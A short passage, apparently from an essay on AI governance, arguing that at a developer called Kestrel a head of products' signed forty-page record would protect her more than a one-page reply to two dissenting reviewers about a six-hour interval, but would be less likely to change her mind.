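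The same could happen at an AI developer that adopted the proposal for named decision owners. Kestrel's head of products could sign a forty-page record of everything she received before the launch. That record would protect her better than a one-page answer to the two reviewers who thought six hours was too slow, but writing the one-page answer would be more likely to change her mind.
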